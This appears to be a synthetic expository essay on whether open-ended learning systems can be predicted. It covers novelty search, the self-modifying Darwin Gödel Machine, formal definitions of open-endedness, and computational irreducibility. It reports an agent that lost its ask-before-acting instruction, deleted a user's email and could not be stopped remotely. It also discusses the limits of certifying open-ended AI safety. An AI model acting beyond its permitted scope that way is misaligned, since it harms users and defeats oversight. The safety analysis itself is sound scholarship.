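# Creativity and Predictability in Open-Ended Learning Systems

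## What open-ended systems are and what it means to predict them

An open-ended system is a process that keeps producing new things, with no fixed end point, and that an observer can keep learning from. Researchers call each product an artifact. It may be an organism, a computer program, a proof, a design, or a policy (in machine learning, a rule for choosing actions). The observer is any person or system that tries to predict later artifacts from those already seen. Biological evolution is the standard example, and many writers also include human science and technology. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict what such a process will produce, and the question has become a practical one now that engineers build open-ended systems out of language models.

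### From artificial life to machine learning

The idea of open-endedness took shape in artificial life, a field that studies living processes by imitating them, mostly in software. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017), an introductory essay, describes life on Earth as a single run of an algorithm that has kept producing new things for several billion years. By contrast, ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which breed candidate solutions to a problem and keep the better ones, settle on an answer or get stuck, usually within days.

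To find out what was missing, researchers built small artificial worlds. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote in the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Ray started with one hand-written program, from which parasites evolved, and then hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of measurements, called activity statistics, of how open-ended such a world is, and a later world called Geb met the standard for the highest grade. Few people were satisfied, since, as Stanley and colleagues recall, anyone watching could see creatures learning to chase each other and not much else. Part of the trouble is that novelty depends on who is judging it. Gears on a bicycle, for example, are an invention only where there are hills and people who care to climb them.

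Lehman and Stanley then separated the idea from virtual worlds. Their algorithm, novelty search, selects candidates that behave differently from those already found, regardless of how well they perform. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that walked better, on average, than those from a search that selected for walking.

Machine learning researchers came to similar methods by their own route. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines an open-ended system as one that produces artifacts that are both novel and learnable to an observer. It counts AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo learned Go largely by playing against itself, and its successive policies kept beating experts who had studied the earlier ones. Another of its examples is POET, which evolves obstacle courses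 together with the agents that must cross them. Language models broadened the field further. *Evolution through Large Models* replaced random mutation with changes generated by a model trained on code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) places that paper early in the line of work leading to agents that rewrite themselves.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for almost any realistic change, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and a surrounding program that lets the model read, write and run code. The model stays frozen, and only the surrounding program changes. The first agent had two tools,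 one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at the start holds only that first one. Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive, by a weighted lottery. If *a* is the share of test tasks that an agent solves and *n* the number of its working children, its weight is

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

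The first factor is larger for stronger agents, and the second is larger for agents with fewer children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets 0.047, so the two are about equally likely to become the next parent. Any agent without a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

The next step is self-modification. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The child attempts ten coding tasks, then fifty more if it has shown that it can still edit code. The most promising agents go on to a larger set. Only children that run and can still edit code join the archive, along with their scores. On SWE-bench,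 a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python software, only 51.3% of the generated agents kept the ability to edit code. The loop then starts again. The agents cannot edit the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents' changes to themselves included finer tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and a routine that attempts a task several times and has another model pick the best attempt. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest one, the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%. The winning agent's family tree shows why. Its ancestors at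 iterations 4 and 56 scored worse than their own parents, so scores at those points were a poor guide to which branch would win.

Successors in 2026 relaxed the design. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let separate branches share experience. Their system scored 71.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 56.7% for a system of the older type. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, had agents revise themselves by comparing attempts across tasks and lineages, which raised one small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the self-modification procedure itself editable and extended it beyond coding, but they say their results do not yet establish unbounded improvement.

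### The argument from surprise

Some researchers draw a strong conclusion about systems of this kind. In steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Designers build an open-ended system so that it keeps surprising its observers.
2. An artifact that surprises an observer is one that the observer did not predict.
3. Therefore nobody can forecast the system's artifacts, or put bounds on them, in advance.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, come close to this when they call unpredictability "not incidental but structurally part" of open-endedness. They imagine a system that makes scientific discoveries, some harmless and some opening the way to dangerous biological agents, and say that nobody can easily tell at the outset which kind it will make. They conclude that unpredictability limits people's ability to anticipate harm, which is a weaker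 claim than step 3. The stronger version deserves attention because, if it is right, nobody could vouch for anything about such a system before running it.

Step 3 conflates two things that people want from a prediction, a forecast and a bound. A forecast states, possibly with probabilities, which artifact or outcome will come, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A bound is a limit that no artifact will exceed. An engineer designing a harbour wall wants to know the highest possible tide, but does not need to know the tide on any particular day. A surprising artifact can fall well within a bound, so premises about surprise do not by themselves show that bounds are unavailable.

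The argument leaves out a third kind of advance knowledge, which is knowledge of invariants. An invariant is a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is true of every later state. For example, a counter might start at zero and move up or down by two after each coin toss, depending on the result. Nobody can tell in advance which number it will show after a thousand tosses, but the number will certainly be even.

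All three are possible for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Based on its record, it is reasonable to forecast that about half of the next twenty children will still be able to edit code. The archive has an upper bound of 81 agents after 80 iterations, because it starts with one agent and each iteration adds at most one. Every agent in the archive could edit code when tested, because the first agent could and the entry rule admits only agents that can. These predictions don't require knowing what the next agent will invent, but they are fairly modest and would not rule out a harmful edit.

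### What "unpredictable" leaves open

Whether a system's output is surprising depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can learn nothing from the designs. A student of aerospace engineering finds them new and learns from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of flight may find nothing new in them. The first premise could therefore be true for the student but not for the alien, so its truth for the student does not support a conclusion about every observer.

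Observers also choose what to predict. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine three times on Polyglot, and the final scores averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Someone who had seen two of those runs could probably have guessed the third score fairly accurately without knowing which edits would produce it. Three runs on one benchmark are limited evidence, but they are enough to show that an artifact can be unpredictable in one feature and fairly predictable in another.

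Predictability also depends on how far ahead the observer looks. A child in the Darwin Gödel Machine is its parent plus one requested change, so an observer can predict most of what the next step will produce, but far less of what will exist eighty steps later. POET's obstacle courses also change by small mutations, so a course's recent ancestors are a good guide to it. A system can also become less surprising over time. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, showed less and less novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

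The word "cannot" in step 3 has a larger ambiguity, because it could mean that prediction is impossible in principle or only difficult in practice. A prediction is impossible in principle if logic or mathematics rules it out for every predictor, and difficult in practice if it is out of reach with present knowledge, time or computing power. For example, whether White can force a win at chess is difficult to determine in practice. The game is finite, so a large enough computation would settle the question, but that computation is far too large to carry out. Zhang and colleagues also mean practical difficulty when they write that proving most self-modifications beneficial is "impossible in practice". More computing power or a better theory may overcome a practical difficulty, but not an impossibility in principle. The second premise concerns what an observer did not predict, so a further argument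 is needed to show that no observer ever could predict it.

### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, were the first to state the problem fully, describing it as a tension between creativity and control. Earlier writers had discussed the safety of open-ended search only in general terms. In most machine learning, which the three call directed search, a designer specifies the desired outcome and optimises for it. In open-ended search, the designer sets incentives and surroundings and hopes that they lead to something good, much as a regulator influences an economy without choosing its products. Biological evolution shows how loosely incentives and outcomes can be connected. Its only incentive was to survive and reproduce, which seems unrelated to general intelligence, yet it produced humans, who then invented birth control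 to avoid reproducing.

A slight early change in an open-ended search may affect everything that follows, because the starting conditions are far from the eventual products and the path between them matters. Ecoffet and colleagues grant that predicting even the general character of the results may therefore seem intractable. But they also say that open-ended search may have higher-level regularities, outcomes towards which many different runs tend, and that designers could learn to exploit these. They cite breeders who made foxes tame within 30 generations, but also the cane toads released in Australia, which wrecked local ecologies without fixing the problem they were meant to solve. As a test, they propose running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies drift apart. They offer few firm recommendations. In writing "seem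 intractable", they claim only that prediction may be difficult in practice, and they leave open whether any stronger claim is true.

There are five main views on how far open-ended systems can be predicted. The first is that they are unpredictable by definition, because a process counts as open-ended only while it keeps producing results its observer can't predict. The second is that, for some processes, no method finds the exact outcome faster than running the process. The third is that anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it. The fourth is that nobody can list the possible artifacts in advance, so a forecaster would have nothing to assign probabilities to. The fifth, more optimistic view is that an observer can sometimes predict a capable system's results without being able to predict its actions, as a beginner at chess can expect to lose to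 a champion without foreseeing any of the champion's moves.

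## The view that such systems are unpredictable by definition

If open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition, a predictable one would be a contradiction in terms. Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design", and Sheth and colleagues base an argument about safety on the same definition. Whether the contradiction is real depends on what the definition requires.

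### The definition

A system *S* produces a sequence of artifacts, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, while an observer *O* watches. After the first *t* artifacts, the observer has a statistical model, X̂ₜ, that can predict any later artifact. A loss function, ℓ, scores each prediction once the artifact has appeared, with a higher loss for a worse prediction. The term ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the loss when the observer uses the model from time *t* to predict the artifact at time *T*. Because the system may involve chance, Hughes and colleagues use the expected loss, E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)], which an experimenter could estimate by averaging it over identical copies of the system.

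A system shows novelty if

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

The same *t* appears on both sides, so the observer's model stays fixed. For any artifact the observer tries to predict, some later artifact is harder to predict. Many later artifacts may be easy to predict, as long as a harder one always comes eventually.

A system is learnable if

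for every *T* and every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Here the artifact stays the same and the model changes. An observer who has seen more of the history predicts a given artifact better than one who has seen less. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a research lab, whose artifacts are its papers, and a student at another lab who reads them. The work is novel in the sense that a student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still. It is learnable if reading the earlier papers helps the student predict what the next one will contain.

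Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. One shows random static. An observer gradually learns the statistics of the static, after which no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static isn't novel. On the other television, someone keeps switching to a new channel whose statistics are unrelated to those of earlier channels. Each switch may surprise the observer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

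The observer also chooses the loss, which determines which features of an artifact matter. The student, for example, will probably ignore a paper's font. The observer can choose any loss, but must do so without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the real artifacts, invent more interesting ones, and declare any system open-ended.

### The argument that unpredictability is structural

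Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition and assume that a lower loss goes with a higher predicted probability. This is true of log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to what happened. They reason that if a frozen model's expected loss is higher on later artifacts, the model must on average have assigned those artifacts a lower probability. So whatever the observer knows at time *t*, less predictable artifacts are still to come. On this reasoning, better engineering could not remove the unpredictability, because a system without it would no longer be open-ended.

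They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a fixed reward. Anyone who knows the reward can at least expect behaviour that earns a lot of it, whereas an open-ended system, they argue, has no fixed reward on which to base predictions. But the definition does not rule out a fixed objective. AlphaGo counts as open-ended, yet it pursues the single fixed objective of winning at Go.

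Their example from practice also fits only loosely. An agent built with the software OpenClaw had an instruction to ask its user before acting. When its working memory filled up, the routine that condenses the memory dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's email. The user could not stop it remotely. This failure may well have been hard to foresee, but it came from a memory limit. An agent with one fixed task and no tendency to produce anything new could have failed the same way.

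### Is predictable open-endedness a contradiction?

The novelty condition is about an observer who stops learning at time *t*, which real observers rarely do. A weather forecast made two weeks ahead is poor, but nobody has to rely on it, because a better one will be available the evening before. Learnability requires this kind of improvement, so an open-ended system must become easier to predict for an observer who keeps learning, even though its later artifacts are increasingly hard to predict for one who has stopped. "Predictable open-endedness" is contradictory only if "predictable" means that somebody could stop watching today and still predict every later artifact about equally well.

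Under this definition, a system is no longer learnable for people once its products become too complex for them to follow. Hughes and colleagues accept that it is then no longer open-ended for people either. The definition therefore excludes some of the most worrying unpredictability, which is slightly odd.

The definition also places no condition on features that the loss does not measure, so they can remain predictable. Anyone watching AlphaGo could have predicted that its next policy would play legal moves on a 19-by-19 board, even though they could not have predicted the policy itself.

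Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues consider an oracle that knows perfect play in Go and watches AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, improve. If the oracle predicts how often each new policy will beat its own, it never finds one novel, because none does better against perfect play than it expects. An average human player finds AlphaZero novel early on, but at some point can't learn anything more from its strange style. AlphaZero is therefore open-ended for an expert during one stretch of training, for an average player during a different stretch, and never for the oracle.

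An observer's memory matters as well as their skill. Someone who reads Wikipedia from simple articles to complex ones may find it open-ended until they begin to forget the earlier articles. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule. A reader with a perfect memory would keep learning for longer, but would eventually run out of articles. For similar reasons, Hughes and colleagues hold that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset, although it may look open-ended to a person.

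If a system runs on a computer, an observer with a copy of the program, the same random numbers and a faster machine could always run the copy ahead and find nothing novel in the original. Sheth and colleagues call such a system "intrinsically unpredictable", which is misleading because the definition describes a relation between a system and an observer. They could fairly reply that the observers who matter for safety are people, and that a perfect predictor's lack of surprise does little to help a human overseer. This is a good reply, but it makes unpredictability a fact about human knowledge and resources, which can change.

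Hughes and colleagues think open-endedness depends on the observer but is not a matter of opinion. Once the observer is specified, whether a system is open-ended has a definite answer, and experimenters can look for it by asking people, or a language model, to predict artifacts or judge how novel they are. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. This would happen if their predictions came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data and favours the shorter ones.

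### Simple processes that meet the definition

The following three examples are not from the literature, but they are easy to check by hand. All of them meet both conditions, yet none is something people would usually call open-ended.

Take a number that halves at every step and then receives a random push:

*X*(*T*) = 0.5 · *X*(*T* − 1) + noise,

where the pushes are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The observer knows this rule, sees the current value, and uses the squared error as the loss. One step ahead, the best prediction is half the current value, and the expected loss is 1, which is the variance of the push. Two steps ahead there are two unknown pushes, but the earlier one has halved by then and contributes only 0.25, for a total of 1.25. Three steps ahead the total is 1.3125. Each extra step adds a quarter of what the previous step added, so the loss creeps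 up towards a ceiling of 4/3, or about 1.333, and never reaches it.

Both inequalities hold exactly. A more distant value is always slightly harder to predict, and an observer who has seen more of the history always predicts better because the target is fewer steps away. Yet this observer knows practically everything about the long run. If the pushes follow a normal distribution, the value a million steps from now has a 95% chance of lying between −2.26 and 2.26. If they are instead spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which also gives a variance of one, the expected losses stay the same, and a value that starts between −3.46 and 3.46 can never leave that range. So a process can satisfy the novelty condition forever and still allow a long-run forecast, as with normal pushes, or a strict bound, as with evenly spread ones.

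Both conditions can also hold without a ceiling, as they do for a random walk. It works like the coin-toss counter described earlier, except that it moves by one at a time. The expected squared error is 1 at one step ahead, 2 at two steps and 1,000 at a thousand steps. But after a thousand steps the walk is certain to be on an even number between −1,000 and 1,000, and it has about a 95% chance of being within 62 of zero. If the observer had instead scored guesses about whether the number is odd or even, the loss would have been zero at every distance and there would have been no novelty.

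Even a lamp, with only two possible artifacts, on and off, can meet the definition of open-endedness for an observer who knows how it works. Suppose that each minute somebody flips its switch with probability 0.1. The chance that the lamp is in its present state after one, two and three minutes is 0.90, 0.82 and 0.756. The observer's expected log loss is 0.33, 0.47 and 0.56, and it keeps rising towards 0.69, the value for a pure guess.

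Under the definition as written, these examples show both that open-ended systems can be statistically predictable and that the definition is too broad. The second conclusion weakens the first, because if nobody would call a lamp open-ended, the predictability of lamps is poor evidence about the systems researchers care about.

The three examples meet the definition because chance accumulates in them, so the expected loss rises with distance even though the observer has nothing left to learn about the rule. Hughes and colleagues expected averaging to deal with pure chance, and it does for a television showing static, because the static is equally strong at all times. They also suggest that in practice it may be useful to subtract from the loss an estimate of the part due to chance. For an observer who knows the rule, this would leave a loss of zero at every distance, so none of the three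 examples would meet the definition.

Other repairs work less well. Requiring the loss to grow without limit would exclude the lamp and the halving number but keep the random walk. Hughes and colleagues also mention a version of learnability that they regard as weaker, in which extra history only has to be unlikely to make a prediction worse. The random walk fails that version because two successive steps cancel out half of the time, and then the guess from two steps back is exactly right while the guess from one step back is off by one. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, an overview of research on artificial life, holds that the continual production of unseen behaviours needs unseen structures to support them. The random walk never builds any. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can keep producing novel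 and learnable policies without getting better at anything, and propose a definition based on the information needed to earn higher rewards.

A stricter definition would not bring the contradiction back. AlphaGo is not a toy process like the lamp, yet its moves were still certain to be legal. A stricter definition would change how much one can infer from toy processes about the statistics of real systems, and that question would have to be settled with evidence.

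### From higher loss to lower probability

Sheth and colleagues' argument has a separate gap. Their assumption is correct for a single artifact, since under log loss a higher loss always means the observer gave that artifact a lower probability. But they then apply it to averages, where it can fail.

Suppose a frozen observer gives a probability of 0.5 to each artifact that appears next month. Its expected log loss is 0.69, and the expected probability is 0.50. For next year's artifacts, the observer gives 0.99 to what happens six times in ten, and 0.01 the other four times. Each confident mistake has a log loss of about 4.6, so the expected loss rises to 1.85, as novelty requires. But the expected probability also rises, to 0.60.

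This observer is overconfident, but the reversal also occurs when an observer's probabilities are exactly right. If such an observer first faces two equally likely artifacts, the expected log loss is again 0.69 and the expected probability is 0.50. If the same observer later faces one familiar artifact with a probability of 72% and a thousand rare ones that share the remaining 28% equally, the expected log loss rises to 2.53, while the expected probability rises slightly to 0.52. The second situation may be fairly typical of a system that mostly produces routine variations and occasionally something strange.

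A claim about a different average still holds. Under log loss, a rise in the expected loss is equivalent to a fall in the geometric mean of the probabilities, which one very small value can lower sharply. For the overconfident observer, it falls from 0.50 to 0.16. So Sheth and colleagues are right that a frozen observer does worse on some later artifacts, if doing worse includes incurring large losses on rare surprises. The geometric mean may even be the more relevant average for safety, since a rare surprise can do most of the harm.

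Sheth and colleagues' conclusion, however, is about harm, which the novelty condition does not mention. They introduce harm separately, as a function that gives each artifact a number, and use it to state when a safety certificate expires. A system that kept inventing ever more surprising chess problems could satisfy the novelty condition forever while the expected harm stayed at zero. They say that novelty and learnability alone do not imply the condition under which a closely related certificate, of alignment with human values, expires. Their advice to keep monitoring a system after its first safety test is still sensible, because the definition gives no assurance that later artifacts will resemble the tested ones.

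### Novelty without a predictive model

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) give an older definition, without loss functions, in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce a token that the observer considers new. A token may be an organism, a goal or a policy. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct tokens, because after any number of them at least one more is still to come.

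Requiring endless novelty does rule out one kind of bound. An open-ended process that writes programs must eventually write one longer than a million characters, because only finitely many programs are that short. But other bounds remain possible. Sigaud and colleagues describe an agent whose target speeds keep rising towards the fastest speed it can reach, so every target is new but none exceeds that limit. They give this, along with an agent that aims to count to ever larger numbers, as a trivial case that their definition allows. To exclude such cases, they suggest that observers could require tokens to be "substantially new", or require the process to keep inventing new kinds of goals as well as new goals.

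Hughes and colleagues present their definition as a more precise version of the same idea, but the two definitions give different results in simple cases. Counting upwards produces a new number every time, so it can satisfy Sigaud and colleagues' definition. Hughes and colleagues' definition excludes it, because an observer who knows how to count predicts every number perfectly. The lamp can satisfy Hughes and colleagues' definition but not Sigaud and colleagues', because it produces nothing new after its first "on" and its first "off".

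A strict test of either definition would take forever. Sigaud and colleagues propose instead to plot the number of new goals an agent discovers over its lifetime and extrapolate the curve. If the curve levels off, the agent is not open-ended, and if it keeps climbing, even slowly, the agent is. A slow climb and a late levelling-off can look the same for a long time, so the verdict would often be uncertain. The proposal is still awkward for the view that open-endedness excludes forecasting, because it uses a forecast to identify open-ended agents.

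### Whether open-endedness can be measured

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who work on artificial life, doubt that any such measurement can succeed. Every measure relies on a model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will sooner or later behave in ways the model does not cover, which the measure will then fail to capture. They illustrate this with eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which the molecules are small programs that copy one another. Parasites appeared, and the other molecules evolved a range of defences. General-purpose measures gave the two researchers a starting point, but they had to develop new measures to analyse particular innovations once they had seen them. They recommend studying the mechanisms that produce open-endedness rather than only trying to quantify it.

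*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of artificial societies of language-model agents, also argues that researchers have long disagreed over definitions because they must choose in advance what to look at, while novelty appears along dimensions nobody fully anticipated. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) likewise finds no full agreement on how to define open-ended evolution, and follows Stepney and Hickinbotham in looking for mechanisms.

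Hughes and colleagues disagree, since under their definition anyone can measure open-endedness once the observer and the loss are specified. That is correct, but the difficulty remains because the observer must choose the loss before learning anything about the system, so the loss may miss whatever turns out to matter. For instance, a loss that compared only the lengths of Stringmol's molecules could miss an important change in how they copy one another.

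The doubt about measurement goes deeper than the argument from the definition, because it concerns whether observers know which questions to ask as well as whether they can answer them. It is most convincing for measures of behaviour. Some other quantities depend on the underlying machinery and stay meaningful whatever the system invents. For example, the programs in an artificial world cannot occupy more memory than the host computer gives them, however they evolve.

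## The view that computation allows no shortcut to the outcome

An observer may be unable to predict what a system will do even with its complete program. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and some scientists believe that for many processes there is no quicker way to learn the outcome than to run them. Both limits appear even in a system as simple as a row of black and white cells.

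### Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together at each step, following one fixed rule. In an elementary cellular automaton, the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, every cell is black or white, and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three adjacent cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives an outcome for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. The physicist Stephen Wolfram ran all of them on a computer in 1981.

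Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell on its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells keep their colour. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a row with one black cell grows leftwards like this:

1 → 11 → 111 → 1101 → 11111 → 110001

In longer runs of rule 110, small structures travel across a regular background and change when they collide. Matthew Cook proved that these collisions make the rule universal, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable starting row.

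### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that such an algorithm existed. A programmer could use it to write a new program, D, which takes the text of any program as input and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if the algorithm's answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, the algorithm's answer about D is therefore wrong. The liar paradox ("this sentence is false") has a similar structure, and *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) explores the connection between such paradoxes, algorithms and dynamical systems.

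Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question about a class of programs undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program in the class. A cellular automaton has no instruction to stop, but Wolfram Science's *Halting problems*, a note in the online edition of Wolfram's main book, gives equivalents of stopping, such as a particular cell turning black. Because the cellular automaton rule 110 can imitate any program, some questions about whether such events ever happen are undecidable across all its starting rows.

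In 1953 Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it behaves that way. Suppose a detector could always tell whether a program would ever delete a user's files. Any program P could be modified so that it can't delete the files itself, with a final line added that deletes them. The combined program would delete the files only if P stops, so the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem covers behaviour over an unlimited run, so it is still possible to check how long a program's text is, or what the program does in its first thousand steps.

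Neither result settles what any one program or starting row will do. When rule 110 starts from a single black cell, some facts about its entire future are easy to work out. The cells to the right of the starting cell stay white forever, because a white cell turns black only if its right-hand neighbour is black. The starting cell stays black forever, because a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black, and its right-hand neighbour is always white. The left edge of the pattern moves outwards by one cell per step. After a million steps, the pattern will be 1,000,001 cells wide and black at both ends, but these facts don't determine the colours of the cells in between.

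### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

What those cells will look like is decidable, since anyone can find out by applying the rule a million times. Wolfram asks whether there is a faster way, as there is for some processes. For example, a million days after a Monday is a Tuesday, because dividing a million by seven leaves a remainder of one. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the process itself.

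Wolfram argues that to make general predictions about a system, a predictor must compute its behaviour faster than the system itself does, which requires being capable of more sophisticated computations. He denies that this is possible, based on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. This principle, which is a conjecture, holds that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are equal in computational sophistication. These include human brains, computers and mathematics, so they have no general advantage over a system like rule 110.

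Wolfram has a more direct argument for universal systems. A universal system can imitate any predictor, so a predictor that was always faster than the system would also have to be faster than itself. However, imitation takes extra steps, so a predictor can be somewhat faster without contradiction. Suppose a predictor works out rule 110's future ten times faster than rule 110 gets there, and rule 110 needs a hundred steps to imitate one step of the predictor. The imitation is then ten times slower than rule 110 itself, which is consistent with the predictor being faster. The argument counts against enormous shortcuts that work for every starting row, but not against modest shortcuts or large ones that work only in special cases. It therefore does not show that prediction takes "almost as many steps" as running the system.

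Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, argues that if the behaviour of an AI or its environment is computationally irreducible, nobody can guarantee what will happen, so nobody can write rules that ensure the AI never does anything bad. He says the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, which means giving up much of the power of computation. He therefore expects any constitution for AIs to have consequences that its drafters did not foresee and may not like.

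Wolfram thinks that every irreducible system still has infinitely many predictable features, which he calls "pockets of computational reducibility". One example is the black cell that always sits at the right-hand end of rule 110's pattern. He thinks that much of science and technology consists of finding such pockets, and that inventions will never run out because there are infinitely many pockets to find. On this view, an open-ended process would always have both surprises and regularities left to discover.

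Wolfram also limits how far the claim applies to current AI. In most neural networks, data passes through once from input to output, and he considers this computation too shallow to be irreducible. ChatGPT feeds its own text back in, which might in principle let it carry out any computation, but in 2023 he thought it did almost no irreducible computation in practice. By that reasoning, irreducibility should matter more for systems that build on their own results over many rounds, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

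In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution, to predict the second half of each from the first. The network was mostly right when the behaviour was simple, but often only vaguely right when it was complicated, missing the details. Irreducibility would lead us to expect this result, though the failure of one fairly small network is weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

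### Shortcuts for coarse descriptions

An observer who does not need every detail may still find a shortcut. Coarse-graining means describing a system by grouped or averaged quantities and dropping the rest. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), tried it on all 256 elementary automata. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell, whose value depended on the block's pattern. They counted an attempt as successful only if the coarse cells exactly followed a rule of their own. For every starting row, running the original automaton for *N* steps and then grouping the cells had to give the same result as grouping them first and running the new rule for one step.

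Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents with left and right or black and white exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they lacked the computing power to find coarse versions of these.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it is white. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and treated each block as one coarse cell, which they coloured black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink steadily from both ends.

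Checking the cases by hand shows that rule 146 produces three black cells in a row only from five black cells in a row. By the same reasoning, those five must have come from seven, and the seven from nine. A block of three is therefore all black after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were all black at the start. An observer can forecast that the longest black run will shrink by two cells per step until it is shorter than three, even without being able to predict the random-looking patterns elsewhere in the row.

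Nobody had proved rule 146 irreducible, however, so the example shows only that a process can look random and still be partly predictable. For an irreducible case, Israeli and Goldenfeld turned to rule 110, which they reduced to rule 0, under which every cell turns white and stays white. The reduction works because rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. If a coarse cell is black only when its block of five cells is exactly 01010, every coarse cell is white after the first step. This prediction is valid, but an observer learns from it only that one small pattern will be missing. Somebody using rule 110 as a computer would learn nothing about the answer. In an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call the resulting dynamics trivial.

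They also found less drastic reductions of rule 110. With blocks of twelve cells, 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns were redundant. But these reductions removed only details that make no difference in the long run, and the coarse automaton was as complex as the original. To show that an irreducible system can have a predictable aspect that isn't trivial, the letter describes an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits alone are easy to predict. This proves that such a system is possible, but only by combining two systems that never affect each other.

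Averages cannot always be predicted either. According to Wolfram Science's *Undecidability in cellular automata*, almost all questions about the ultimate behaviour of one-dimensional automata are undecidable, even those about average properties such as the density of black cells. Questions about a finite number of steps tend to be decidable. Whether a coarse description helps therefore depends on the system and on how far ahead the observer needs to predict.

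### Whether predictions have to be exact

Tabatabaei Ghomi (*Setting the Demons Loose*, 2022) argues that irreducibility rules out only predictions that meet a standard of perfection. He finds Wolfram's definition ambiguous and tries several ways of making it precise. On one reading, irreducibility is a form of the halting problem. That would rule out a single algorithm for every case, but scientists could still have many algorithms that each handle a broad range of cases.

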